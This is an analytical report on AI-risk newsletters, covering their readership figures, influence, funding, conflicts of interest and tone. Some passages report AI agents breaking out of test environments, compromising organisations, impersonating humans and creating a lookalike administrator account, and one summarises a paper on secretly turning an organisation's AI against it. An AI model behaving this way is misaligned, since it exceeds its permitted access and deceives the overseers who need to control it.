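Nobody has measured how often any of the four newsletters is wrong. Astral Codex Ten, a Substack that publishes long lists of links on all kinds of subjects, offers a rough comparison. In *Links For July 2026 (Part 1)* (2026), the writer warns that he has not verified each link, and that commenters find about two or three per post to be wrong or misleading. That post had 40 links, since the numbering in *Links For July 2026 (Part 2)* (2026) starts at 41, so commenters find problems with roughly 5 to 8 per cent of them. The true share is presumably higher, because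 readers do not check everything. The error rate may be lower for a writer like Clark, who covers four papers and reads them closely, and higher for anyone covering breaking news.

Comments get errors corrected only if someone reads the post carefully and the writer acts on what they find. The introduction to the Center's issue 74 says the issue will cover the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. But the title and subtitle list the encyclical, the Center's own paper and a mathematical result, and the first three stories match them. The sentence about the court case looks left over from an earlier issue, and it was still in the newsletter's web feed ten days later.

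### Do the writers use AI tools?

None of the issues described above has a note on whether AI helped find, summarise or edit the material. On his About page, Mowshowitz sets terms for companies that want to train AI on his work but does not mention whether he uses AI to produce it. On the Import AI page, Clark writes that the newsletter is "written by me", which leaves open whether he uses AI for research or editing. The lack of disclosure is weak evidence either way, because writers who use no AI have little reason to announce it.

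Three of the four have reported on or complained about other people's AI-written prose. The Center reported that one writer had compiled evidence that AI may have helped word or revise parts of the encyclical, and noted that the Pope had told priests not to use AI to write homilies. Hashim repeated TIME's remark that a report by the software organisation Mozilla had "telltale signs" of AI writing. Mowshowitz wrote in July that he increasingly noticed AI-written prose, especially Claude's. He found it hard to read and wondered whether anyone else cared.

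## How many people read them, and do they influence decisions?

Most AI-risk newsletters that publish a figure have between 10,000 and 100,000 subscribers. The AI Safety Newsletter had over 23,000 in May 2026, according to its Substack page. Transformer reported over 11,000 in a job advertisement from 9 April 2026, *We're hiring a Head of Audience*, and set a goal of more than 20,000 by the end of the year.

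The Future of Life Institute says its monthly newsletter has over 40,000 subscribers. Clark writes in the biography on his website that 70,000 people read his newsletter, Import AI, each week. The page is undated, but it mentions two appointments that ended in 2024, so he must have written or updated it in that year or later.

Mowshowitz gives no readership figure on the About page of his newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase. YesPress' *Zvi Mowshowitz*, an online profile from about April 2026, gives a figure of over 33,000 but cites no source, so the true number could be quite different.

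Some sceptics have more subscribers. The front page of Marcus on AI shows over 123,000. Ed Zitron argues in Where's Your Ed At that the AI industry is a financial bubble. He reported that his mailing list grew from about 47,000 to about 88,500 during 2025, and he wanted 150,000 by the end of 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor say over 60,000 people read AI as Normal Technology.

Writers who explain the technology or help readers use it reach even more people. Timothy B. Lee's Understanding AI has over 270,000 free subscribers, according to the Substack directory Sidestack (*AI as Normal Technology* page). Sebastian Raschka, who writes technical articles on how language models are built, announced in 2026 that he had reached 200,000 subscribers (*200,000 Subscribers*). The Rundown AI, a weekday newsletter of AI news and tips for professionals, claims 2.1 million.

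| Newsletter | Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | over 11,000 subscribers | 9 April 2026 | Transformer |
| AI Safety Newsletter | over 23,000 subscribers | May 2026 | AI Safety Newsletter |
| Don't Worry About the Vase | over 33,000 subscribers | about April 2026 | YesPress, a third party |
| Future of Life Institute Newsletter | over 40,000 subscribers | about September 2026 | Future of Life Institute |
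| AI as Normal Technology | over 60,000 readers | October 2025, unchanged in June 2026 | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Import AI | 70,000 weekly readers | undated, 2024 or later | Clark |
| Where's Your Ed At | about 88,500 subscribers | end of 2025 | Where's Your Ed At |
| Marcus on AI | over 123,000 subscribers | November 2025, unchanged in November 2026 | Marcus |
| Raschka's newsletter | 200,000 subscribers | 2026 | Raschka |
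| Understanding AI | over 270,000 free subscribers | June 2026 | Sidestack, a third party |
| The Rundown AI | 2.1 million subscribers | late 2026 | The Rundown AI |

The Rundown AI has about 90 times as many subscribers as the AI Safety Newsletter. Even if the smaller figures are off by a third, far more people subscribe to newsletters about using AI than to newsletters about its dangers.

### What the figures measure

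A subscriber count is the number of email addresses on a list. It includes people who have stopped opening the newsletter, until the writer removes their addresses, and it counts people twice if they signed up with both a work and a private address. The Rundown AI says it cleans its lists every week. The AI-risk newsletters in the table do not say whether they clean theirs.

Publishers use an issue's open rate to estimate how many subscribers read it. The newsletter service puts a tiny invisible image in each email and records when a subscriber's email program fetches it. Since 2021, Apple's Mail program has fetched these images in advance for people who use its privacy setting, so the service records opens that never happened. It also misses real opens when an email program blocks images.

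The Rundown AI describes all 2.1 million of its subscribers as "daily active readers", but it reports an open rate of 54.8%, which would mean about 1.15 million opens per issue. It tells advertisers to expect 900,000 to 1 million views of an advertisement, or 43 to 48% of the list. Between 2,000 and 4,000 people click on the main advertisement, at most one subscriber in 500.

The figures for AI-risk newsletters don't include open rates. If the AI Safety Newsletter had the open rate implied by the Rundown AI's advertising figures, about 10,000 or 11,000 people would open each issue. The real number could be higher, because its readers chose a narrower subject and may be more attentive. Clark writes that 70,000 people "read" Import AI, but he may be counting subscribers.

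Subscriber counts also miss people who read on the web. Mowshowitz posts everything free on Substack and WordPress and asks people to subscribe only if they want emails, so many of his regular readers may not be on his list. In *2025 was an excellent year for this blog*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke reported about 700,000 page views in December 2025 and just over 2,500 email subscribers. His case is extreme, because he had offered email for only about seven months, and one person can account for many page views. Page views are becoming less useful too. The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog about academic publishing, found its readership "increasingly difficult to measure" in 2025 and thought other websites had the same problem.

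Podcast listeners are also missing, including those who follow the AI Safety Newsletter's audio edition. Pod Engine, a podcast directory, lists audio versions of Mowshowitz's posts, including his weekly update from 8 October 2026.

The mailing lists of Transformer, the AI Safety Newsletter, the Future of Life Institute and Import AI add up to about 144,000 subscribers, but many people take more than one newsletter. If everyone on the three shorter lists also read Import AI, the total audience would be 70,000. The actual figure must be between the two, and is probably well below 144,000, because these writers recommend one another and several write for the same small professional community.

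Publishers sometimes count the same subscriber more than once. On an earlier advertising page, *Why Work With Us?*, The Rundown AI claimed over 2 million subscribers across three newsletters with 1.35 million, 375,000 and 250,000. Those add up to 1.975 million, so the company counted people once for each newsletter they took. Its three current lists add up to about 3.2 million, but it now claims over 3.5 million.

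#### Two counts for one newsletter

AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, said on 2 December 2025 that Transformer had over 13,000 subscribers. Four months later, Transformer itself said it had over 11,000 and was growing fast. Both statements could be literally true, but a newsroom promoting its growth is unlikely to understate its subscriber count by about 2,000.

Transformer may have deleted inactive addresses during the winter. AIWI may have included followers, who see a writer's posts in Substack's app but do not get the emails, or it may have made a mistake. Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened.

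Transformer's own figure is safer. Its staff can see the subscriber list, and they were trying to impress job applicants, so they had reason to give the highest number they could defend.

Writers' own figures can still go out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor's page gave 60,000 in both October 2025 and June 2026, when Sidestack showed over 78,000. Sidestack's count for Nathan Lambert's Interconnects was 71,000, close to the 70,000 that Lambert reported in *State of the blog, mid-2026* (2026), which makes Sidestack's figure for Narayanan and Kapoor more believable. Marcus's page also showed the same total a year apart, so either he stopped gaining readers or nobody updated the number.

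The Future of Life Institute says its monthly newsletter goes to "40,000+ subscribers." Further down the same page, it invites people to join "70,000+ others" who get periodic updates. The larger number probably covers a wider mailing list, so it isn't a reliable measure of the newsletter's readership.

### Who the readers are

The Rundown AI publishes the most detailed description of its readers, because it sells advertising. It says that 45.9% are founders or executives, 83% have at least a bachelor's degree and more than 80% live in the United States. Nearly half told the company that new AI tools and products interested them most, and 87% wanted to use AI tools in their work. The company does not say how many people answered its survey or how it chose them. Keen readers are more likely to fill in a survey, so they may be overrepresented in these figures.

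There is much less evidence for AI-risk newsletters. The closest thing to a survey is still Shah's 2019 check of 25 names. Since then, writers have mostly described their readers in general terms. Narayanan and Kapoor name researchers, policymakers, journalists and AI enthusiasts. Lambert says his most loyal readers are largely researchers at AI companies, leading investors, students who want such jobs, and "policymakers obsessed with the frontier". He probably knows these readers well, since he talks to many of them in a private online forum and at small events, but he has much less contact with his tens of thousands of other readers.

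In April 2025 Transformer said it wanted to become the leading publication for "AI decision-makers". A year later it reported "a particular expansion in DC", without giving a number, and was advertising on LinkedIn, which lets advertisers target people by job and employer. This is better evidence of the audience Transformer wants than of the audience it has. Substack gives writers their subscribers' email addresses, so Transformer could roughly check its reach in government by counting the government addresses, though it would miss officials who signed up with private ones.

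Likes and comments are weak evidence of who is reading. In mid-December 2025, two recent Transformer posts had 12 likes each, while Marcus's posts from late October and early November 2026 had between about 150 and 470. That is roughly one like per thousand subscribers for Transformer and one to four per thousand for Marcus. The difference may only reflect the kind of reader each attracts, since a congressional aide who reads a policy briefing at work has little reason to press the like button.

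Lambert calls views and likes "vanity metrics". In 2026 he decided to let only paying subscribers comment, because his popular posts were drawing large numbers of poor comments, many obviously written by AI.

### Influence on government

A newsletter with few subscribers can reach officials, as Transformer's private edition did. It is harder to show that a newsletter changed a decision. The best evidence would be a decision-maker who named the newsletter as a reason, or a change that other causes don't explain well. Most documented cases show something weaker, such as an official answering a writer or agreeing to meet one.

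Dean Ball, who wrote the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, is often the first example given of a newsletter writer gaining influence. In April 2025 he became a senior adviser on AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president. FedScoop's report on the appointment, *OSTP taps policy scholar Dean Ball as AI, emerging tech advisor*, quoted his blog, so at least one newsroom treated it as a guide to his views.

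The administration published its AI Action Plan that summer. Ball then left to become a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and said he would keep writing the newsletter, according to ExecutiveGov's *Dean Ball Appointed Senior Fellow at Foundation for American Innovation*. In July 2026 he joined OpenAI to lead a team that would help the company's leaders shape policy on frontier AI (Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?*).

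Hyperdimensional may have made Ball better known to the people who hired him at the White House, but that is an inference from the order of events. He also had other qualifications. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, introduced him as a former research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, who had earlier managed a programme on state and local government. Berkman Klein Center's *Dean Woodley Ball*, a speaker biography, also lists a policy fellowship at an organisation called Fathom. Presidents often recruit advisers from think tanks, including many who have never written a newsletter.

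The newsletter's effect on the plan is even less certain. Republic World calls Ball the plan's architect, but he worked on it as an official, in an office that also included its director, Michael Kratsios, and another AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan. Someone could test the connection by checking whether the plan contains proposals that Ball had published before April 2025 and that nobody else in the administration had made.

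His path is also unusual among the writers described earlier. Miles Brundage, Steven Adler and Helen Toner held influential positions before they started their newsletters, so their readers may follow them because of those positions.

Jack Clark got a direct response from the White House in October 2025. On the 13th he published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) in Import AI, an essay he had first given as a speech. He wrote that AI systems' growing awareness of their own situation was a sign of something complex inside them that people could neither fully explain nor predict, and that he found this very frightening. The next day David Sacks, the White House official in charge of AI policy, replied to a post by Clark on X and accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", meaning an effort to bend the rules in its own favour. *Anthropic Is Running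 a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported the exchange.

This case shows that Clark can get a senior official's attention within a day. It is weaker evidence of Import AI's influence, because Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic and Sacks was attacking the company. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a wave of state AI laws that he said was hurting start-ups. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) described the exchange as an existing cold war between the two sides becoming public. Sacks did not change his position, and he would probably have ignored the same essay from an unknown writer.

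On 11 December 2025 Transformer reported, from unnamed sources, that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had proposed replacing the whole text of the RAISE Act, a state bill on AI safety, with the wording of a Californian law, SB 53. Transformer evidently had sources who knew about the negotiations. Early reporting of a proposal also gives opponents time to object before it is final, but it is not known whether anyone in New York acted differently because of the article.

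Shortly before Anthropic released its whistleblowing policy, Transformer published a long article on whistleblowing in the AI industry, which AIWI drew attention to. The policy's release was already imminent, so the article cannot have caused Anthropic's decision to publish it. A more plausible cause is AIWI's campaign for AI companies to publish such policies.

Gary Marcus met Pope Leo XIV on 30 October 2026 and wrote about it for his subscribers the next day. The Pope's encyclical on AI had come out months earlier, so the meeting could not have influenced it. Marcus was a well-known scientist and author long before he had 123,000 subscribers, so the invitation may have had nothing to do with his newsletter.

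### The share-price falls of February 2026

The strongest claim that a newsletter influenced markets concerns "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", which Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published on Substack on Sunday 22 February 2026. Its founder, James van Geelen, wrote it with Alap Shah as a fictional report from June 2028. In the story, AI agents replace large numbers of office workers, the unemployed stop spending, and the American stock market falls 38% from its peak. Van Geelen and Shah said it was not a prediction.

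The next day the Dow Jones index of large American companies lost over 800 points, and only 27% of stocks rose. Software, payment and delivery companies fell hardest. TheStreet Pro, an investment site, called the scenario the main reason for the fall. TechCentral.ie's *Dark AI worldview frightens US stock markets* (2026) reported that observers had linked the scenario to the S&P 500's fall of more than 1% that week and to IBM's largest one-day drop in 25 years. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) wrote more cautiously that the dip "may have been the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

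There were other causes that day. IBM fell 13.2% after Anthropic suggested that its Claude Code tool could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many companies still use on IBM mainframes, according to AllMind's market news summary, *IBM's rout, 'ghost' GDP*. Investors were also worried about new tariffs, according to a report by Fintool's AI agent (Fintool, 2026). Both sources are weak, but the IBM explanation is specific and fits a company that earns money from mainframes better than a story about unemployment does.

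Investors were already nervous about AI when Citrini's scenario appeared. Fortune (2026) reported that Matt Shumer, an AI executive, had published an essay earlier that month warning office workers to be afraid, and that it had drawn 85 million views on X. The Edge Singapore wrote that the "scare trade", a run of selling over fears of AI, had erupted "again" that Monday, so investors had sold for similar reasons before.

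The pattern of losses helps somewhat to separate the causes. Anthropic's COBOL announcement could explain IBM's fall, but it has no obvious bearing on the delivery company DoorDash or on American Express, both of which also fell sharply. Citrini's scenario, in which AI agents and unemployment upset ordinary spending, could explain both. But retailers, which would be among the first to suffer if consumers stopped spending, held up well that day. Investors seem to have sold the companies they thought AI might replace without accepting the economic collapse in the rest of the scenario. Tariffs could also account for part of the fall, and closing prices alone cannot show how much each cause contributed. A better test would compare minute-by-minute prices with the time of each announcement.

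It is easier to show that Wall Street noticed the scenario than that the scenario affected prices. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* that by 26 February Citadel Securities, one of the largest trading firms in America, had published a rebuttal arguing that the real crisis was ignorance of basic economics. Fortune called Citrini the top finance newsletter on Substack, while Bloomberg and The Edge Singapore described it as little known. Many of the investors who reacted had probably never subscribed and came across the scenario through social media or the news.

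## Who pays for them, and which writers have a stake in what they cover?

The AI Safety Newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase and most of Import AI are free to read. Their funding can come from philanthropic grants, an advocacy organisation's budget, readers who choose to pay, or a writer's employer. Some of these funders also have an interest in the news the writers cover.

### Grants: Transformer

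Transformer is a project of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which supports reporters through grants and fellowships. Most of Transformer's money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Tarbell has other funders and publishes a list of them.

A newsroom costs far more to run than a one-person digest. In April 2026 Transformer (2026) offered a new head of audience £62,000 to £78,000 a year in Britain, or $92,000 to $128,000 in the United States. If all six staff earned within the British range, their salaries alone would total £372,000 to £468,000 a year. To cover that from readers, Transformer would need £34 to £43 a year from every one of the roughly 11,000 people then on its list. At its present size it could hardly survive without donors.

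Transformer says its funders have no part in choosing stories and do not review or influence its reporting. Its staff promise to disclose the relationship whenever they write about a funder or interview someone who works for one. They also say they are independent of Tarbell, their publisher, but Hashim, who edits Transformer, is also on Tarbell's leadership team.

As worded on Transformer's About page, the disclosure rule covers funders and their employees, but not other organisations that take money from the same donor. *The Power Grab of the AI Doomers* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) names Open Philanthropy among the funders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A Transformer reporter could quote one of the institute's researchers without mentioning that Transformer and the institute have shared a donor, and still follow the rule.

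A donor can also shape coverage by choosing which newsroom to fund, without speaking to an editor. Transformer's staff say they see a "non-negligible chance" that AI will soon reshape society and bring serious risks. A donor who shares this belief has little reason to interfere. Transformer does publish its beliefs and its main funder's name on the same page, so readers of that page can consider them together.

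### An advocacy organisation's budget: the Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety runs the AI Safety Newsletter with its own staff. In *AI Safety Newsletter #70*, it advertised for an editor alongside a head of public engagement, a programme manager and an operations associate. Subscriptions are free. The Center asks for donations on its website, so philanthropy pays for at least part of this newsletter too, but here the Center's leaders decide how much to spend on it.

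Those leaders also help write the newsletter, and the by-line names the Center for AI Safety alongside Hendrycks. Readers therefore get the organisation's own view of events. The Center describes its work as research, field-building and advocacy, and the newsletter can cover all three.

When the Center for AI Safety covered its own work in issues 74 and 77 of its newsletter, readers could see the connection. The second story in issue 74 was about a Center paper on how adversaries might secretly turn an organisation's AI systems against it, and how fear of this might make governments and companies more cautious. The Center named itself as the publisher, explained the argument step by step, recommended the full paper and said that the idea complements *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper it had published the year before. In issue 77 it reported that Meta's new model, Muse Spark 1.1, had the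 best score on a test of political manipulation, and said that it had developed the test.

### Readers and clients: Zvi Mowshowitz

Paid subscribers to Don't Worry About the Vase get nothing extra, and Mowshowitz asks readers not to pay unless they want to give him money and can afford it. He says the payments motivate him, help him justify spending more time on writing, and give him a budget for hiring help. Anyone who wants to give more can become a "founding member".

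He also works as a consultant, charging $1,000 an hour with a two-hour minimum, or $500 an hour for non-commercial projects he considers clearly worthwhile. Clients can hire him to write a post. He says he can usually write one in three hours if he already knows what he wants to say, so a post costs about $3,000, or $1,500 at the lower rate. He refuses jobs that he thinks would do more harm than good. His About page has no list of clients and no rule for labelling posts that clients have paid for.

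Mowshowitz has also signed confidentiality agreements. He says none of them stops him from revealing that it exists, so a reader could ask whether he has one with a particular company. He tries not to give secrets away through what he leaves out, which protects his sources but makes it hard for readers to tell when a confidence has affected his coverage.

Mowshowitz (2026) both criticises and praises Anthropic in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calling it "a frustrating company" with a safety culture that is relatively strong but still inadequate. He had also doubted that passing a draft AI bill leaked from the company would be better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. This mix of praise and criticism is what one would expect from a writer who doesn't depend on Anthropic, though a careful writer who did might produce something similar.

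Readers' money may bring its own pressure. People who choose to pay someone to write about AI risk probably worry about it already, so Mowshowitz might lose some of them if he decided the danger was small. His published rules can't prevent this pressure, and he may not notice it.

### An employer: Jack Clark

Clark started Import AI years before Anthropic existed. He now sells subscriptions to the newsletter, but he also has an interest in Anthropic's success because he co-founded the company and holds a senior post there.

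That interest is now very large. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that price, one-thousandth of the company would be worth $1.5 billion. A co-founder almost certainly holds shares, and no newsletter with 70,000 readers could earn a comparable amount.

It is less clear which way Clark's stake would bias him. When he writes that AI systems frighten him, he is warning readers about his own company's products, but he is also supporting Anthropic's image as the careful AI company. That image is roughly what David Sacks accused Anthropic of exploiting when he attacked Clark's essay in October 2025. Readers can consider both possibilities if they know where Clark works, but otherwise they may take him for a detached observer.

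### How Clark and Newton tell their readers

Newton begins his columns on AI with a notice. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) opens with "This is a column about AI. My fiancé works at Anthropic", followed by a link to his full ethics disclosure. The column was about Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

The notice gives readers a reason to check whether Newton treated the company too gently. He didn't obviously do that in this column. He wrote that people could reasonably accuse AI companies of marketing and of seeking rules that favour themselves, and he mentioned that Anthropic's models had broken out of their test environments and compromised at least three organisations. The wording of the notice also suits columns on Anthropic's competitors, which matters because a damaging story about OpenAI could help Anthropic.

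Clark clearly discloses his job at Anthropic in the first sentence of the biography on his personal website. The biography gives his title as head of policy, though by July 2026 he was head of public benefit. People who only read the emails may never see the biography, but many subscribers will know about his job anyway, and some will have subscribed because of it.

Clark's stake is much more direct than Newton's, so a notice in the issue itself would be at least as useful. It would apply to many issues, because he covers research by and about competing companies, such as the test of OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents in issue 457. A fair comparison with Newton would require checking every Import AI issue that mentions Anthropic or a direct competitor and recording whether Clark names his employer there.

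### The statement against Anthropic

The clearest recent test of disclosure came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when a large group of scientists, lawyers, campaigners and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. In three sentences they accused the company of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape control, of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees, and of weakening its safety pledges. They called on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power".

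Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, an article for the technology site The Next Web, reported that the Center for AI Safety had organised the statement. The Center was less direct about its role. Its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), opens with the news that the Center had "joined a rare coalition of prominent figures" in signing the statement. On the statement's website, the Center appears only in two contact addresses and as Hendrycks's employer at the end of a long list of signatories.

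Six days after the statement appeared, the AI Safety Newsletter covered it in its lead story. Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote in the second paragraph that the statement "was led by CAIS", which is clearer than the opening of the press release.

A reader who only skimmed the issue could have missed the disclosure. The headline, "Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public", doesn't name the accuser, and the summary at the top mentions "a public statement" without naming the organiser. The disclosure uses the Center's initials, but the welcome message gives only its full name, so a first-time reader might not connect the two.

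The wording also favours the Center's side. Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote that the statement "highlighted Anthropic's risk-taking" and "points out" things about the company, using verbs that writers normally reserve for facts. Constantin, who had no part in the campaign, put the same charges under the heading "What the coalition alleges". Hendrycks could hardly have been neutral, since he runs the organisation that led the statement, signed it, spoke to the press on its behalf, and then put his name to the newsletter's report of it.

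Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* on the Swiss news site Watson, counted about 430 on the evening of the 19th. The two figures are compatible, because the list stayed open and the statement got a lot of publicity between those dates.

The Center's stake probably affected how the issue presented its subject more than the choice of subject. Hiscott and Hendrycks described Anthropic's share sale as the largest ever, so almost any newsletter about AI would have covered it that week. An outside editor might have given the statement less space, or asked Anthropic's supporters about the accusations.

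Readers would have had trouble finding a detached second opinion in the other newsletters. Gary Marcus signed the statement, as did Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI; and three leading figures at the Future of Life Institute. Marcus and all three organizations publish newsletters. Clark works for the company the signatories were accusing.

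Some signatories had commercial interests too. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, which competed with Anthropic, and now runs another AI company, River AI. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes openly available models. The website lists these affiliations next to their names.

### The dispute over money

Critics of the AI-safety movement have long argued that donors' money, rather than the evidence, is why so many people write about catastrophe. In *The Power Grab of the AI Doomers*, an essay for the magazine UnHerd that she reposted on AI Panic in October 2026, Weiss-Blatt blames "extravagantly funded AI Doomers" and a credulous press for the public's interest in extinction.

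Weiss-Blatt's strongest evidence is her specific, checkable claims about funding. She lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's funders as Open Philanthropy (founded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna), the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype. She adds that Tallinn has helped direct hundreds of millions of dollars through the Survival and Flourishing Fund to organisations concerned with existential risk from AI.

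It is much harder to show that the money changed what anyone believes. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute more than two decades ago, and its donors may have chosen it because they already agreed with him. Similarly, Hashim worked in the effective altruism movement before he started Transformer. Much of Weiss-Blatt's essay objects to the surveillance that governments might need to enforce a ban on superintelligence, and the strength of that objection doesn't depend on who paid for the proposal.

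A more careful version of her argument would not depend on whether writers are sincere. Donors can influence coverage without changing anyone's mind if they can decide who gets to write full-time. Transformer fits this argument well. Without philanthropy there would probably be fewer articles about AI risk, even if every writer's opinion stayed the same. But that does not make the articles wrong, and sceptics such as Marcus have larger audiences than most of the grant-funded newsletters.

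Tyler Johnston runs the Midas Project, a group that scrutinises AI companies, and writes for a Substack called Model Republic. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that people with links to the AI industry are spreading much of the criticism of AI-safety groups, including the claim that those groups are running a paid campaign.

Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets, and picked out dozens of accounts promoting the criticism. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. One called effective altruism a "doomer cult", another linked AI safety to the "woke left", and a third targeted the evaluation group METR. All nine became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned on 8 September. He found that some of the most active accounts had ties to Leading The Future and Innovation Council Action, two political groups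 with industry connections. Others had ties to the White House or to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of that advocacy.

This is good evidence that people with an interest in light regulation took part in the backlash, but it doesn't show how much of it they caused. Johnston selected accounts because they were promoting the criticism, so he could not measure what share of all critics had industry links. Many people reacting separately to Coxon's announcement, which had 173 million views, would also produce a sudden rise. His remark that some tabloid articles "look as if they may have been planted" is only a suspicion.

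Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to spread the message about AI risk and that they deserve scepticism too. He also reports that several of the busiest critics have no known ties to the industry, including Brian Roemmele, Mike Adams and some people on the left who think companies exaggerate the danger to promote their products. He concludes that the accusation of running a funded campaign applies equally to both sides.

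He is not neutral either. Two months later he signed the statement against Anthropic, and in July the AI Safety Newsletter had used the Midas Project's work as its source for a claim that SpaceXAI might have broken California law.

The statement counts against one version of the critics' theory. Some of the accounts Johnston studied claimed that AI-safety groups exist to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. But the Center for AI Safety, one of the best-known such groups, led a public attack on Anthropic just before its share sale and accused it of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Sacks had made a similar accusation against the company a year earlier. The signatories included Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible, and people who want to stop AI development. The statement doesn't settle the broader question of whether donors have too much influence over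 the debate.

Both sides also spend money on elections. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reported that Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, had lost a Democratic primary for Congress after becoming the focus of heavy spending by super PACs with opposing views on AI regulation. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns. The Center gave the story one sentence and did not name the committees.

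## What tone do they take?

A reader who calls a newsletter alarmist may mean that its writer thinks disaster is likely, that the wording is emotional, or that the writer keeps urging people to act. These traits often don't occur together. Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expect AI to cause human extinction and explain why in calm prose. Merchant (2026) is much angrier, though he wrote in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* that AI will not cause human extinction.

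### How likely do they think disaster is?

MIRI is the most pessimistic of the organisations and writers that publish newsletters. In *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the subject, Rob Bensinger and colleagues (2025) wrote that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". They could not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

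MIRI's estimate covers what would happen if someone built superintelligence soon, and MIRI wants governments to make sure nobody does. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10%. His figure already allows for the chance that nobody builds such a system or that someone learns to control it. People in the field call a number like Hubinger's a p(doom), short for "probability of doom", and Merchant reports that figures of 10 to 25% are common in the industry. Comparing Hubinger's 10% directly with MIRI's "expected outcome" exaggerates how far apart they are.

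Mowshowitz is worried but less certain. In *AI #196*, from late November 2026, he wrote that he was thankful that "we are not dead yet, nor do we yet seem doomed" (Mowshowitz, 2026). A month earlier he had written that things look "rather grim for everyone" if the technical problems go well beyond what a careful company could solve, and left readers to decide whether they do.

The Center for AI Safety usually avoids numbers. Its best-known statement on AI risk, which Hinton and many other scientists signed in 2023, begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, so someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% could both sign.

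Newton gives no estimate either, though he thinks the warnings deserve to be taken seriously. Lambert, of Interconnects, thinks complete extinction is so unlikely that it "isn't worth discussing", but he thinks people should debate the chances of AI-caused disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or biological attacks. He also complains that people use "existential risk" to mean very different things, which would make their estimates hard to compare even if they all gave one. Merchant, the most skeptical, gives no estimate because he rejects the idea of existential risk.

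### How emotional is the wording?

MIRI's prose is the plainest of the group. Bensinger and colleagues set out their argument in five numbered steps, from the claim that AI will not stop at human ability to the claim that governments can still prevent a catastrophe. They use phrases such as "moderately surprised" that would fit in a technical report.

The Center for AI Safety also writes plainly. Its newsletter's online archive lists twelve issues from June to November 2026, and none of their titles includes the word "extinction". The strongest words in the titles are "Hackpocalypse", which the writers put in quotation marks, and "Recklessness", which is an accusation someone made. Most of the titles, such as "The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI", report an event as a newspaper would.

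A plainly worded title can still sound alarming because of its verb. After OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* (2026) was titled "Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic". In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, an article on the technology site Techdirt, Moody (2026) called "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits clickbait headlines and hides important issues. But he had trouble avoiding such language himself, writing a few lines later that OpenAI's agents had impersonated humans and used an old German-language wiki to collaborate on their tasks. There may be no neutral verb for some of this behavior, such as when a program created an account under an administrator's name with one letter swapped for a Cyrillic lookalike.

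Mowshowitz alternates between alarm and jokes, often within a few lines. When Anthropic warned investors that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration in AI progress, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, called this "a highly scary sentence" for a company to put in a share prospectus. He followed this with a contents list full of jokes. Clark has become more solemn since he joked about superintelligence in 2016, as his October 2025 essay shows.

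Transformer's reporters mostly write like political correspondents. When Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, brought forward an economic plan for AI in August 2026, the reporter treated it as a political tactic: "This is a messaging bill, not something anyone thinks will pass this Congress" (Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*). The reporter then explained whom Casar was trying to reach and why it mattered for the 2028 elections, but gave no sign in the passage of being frightened of AI or not.

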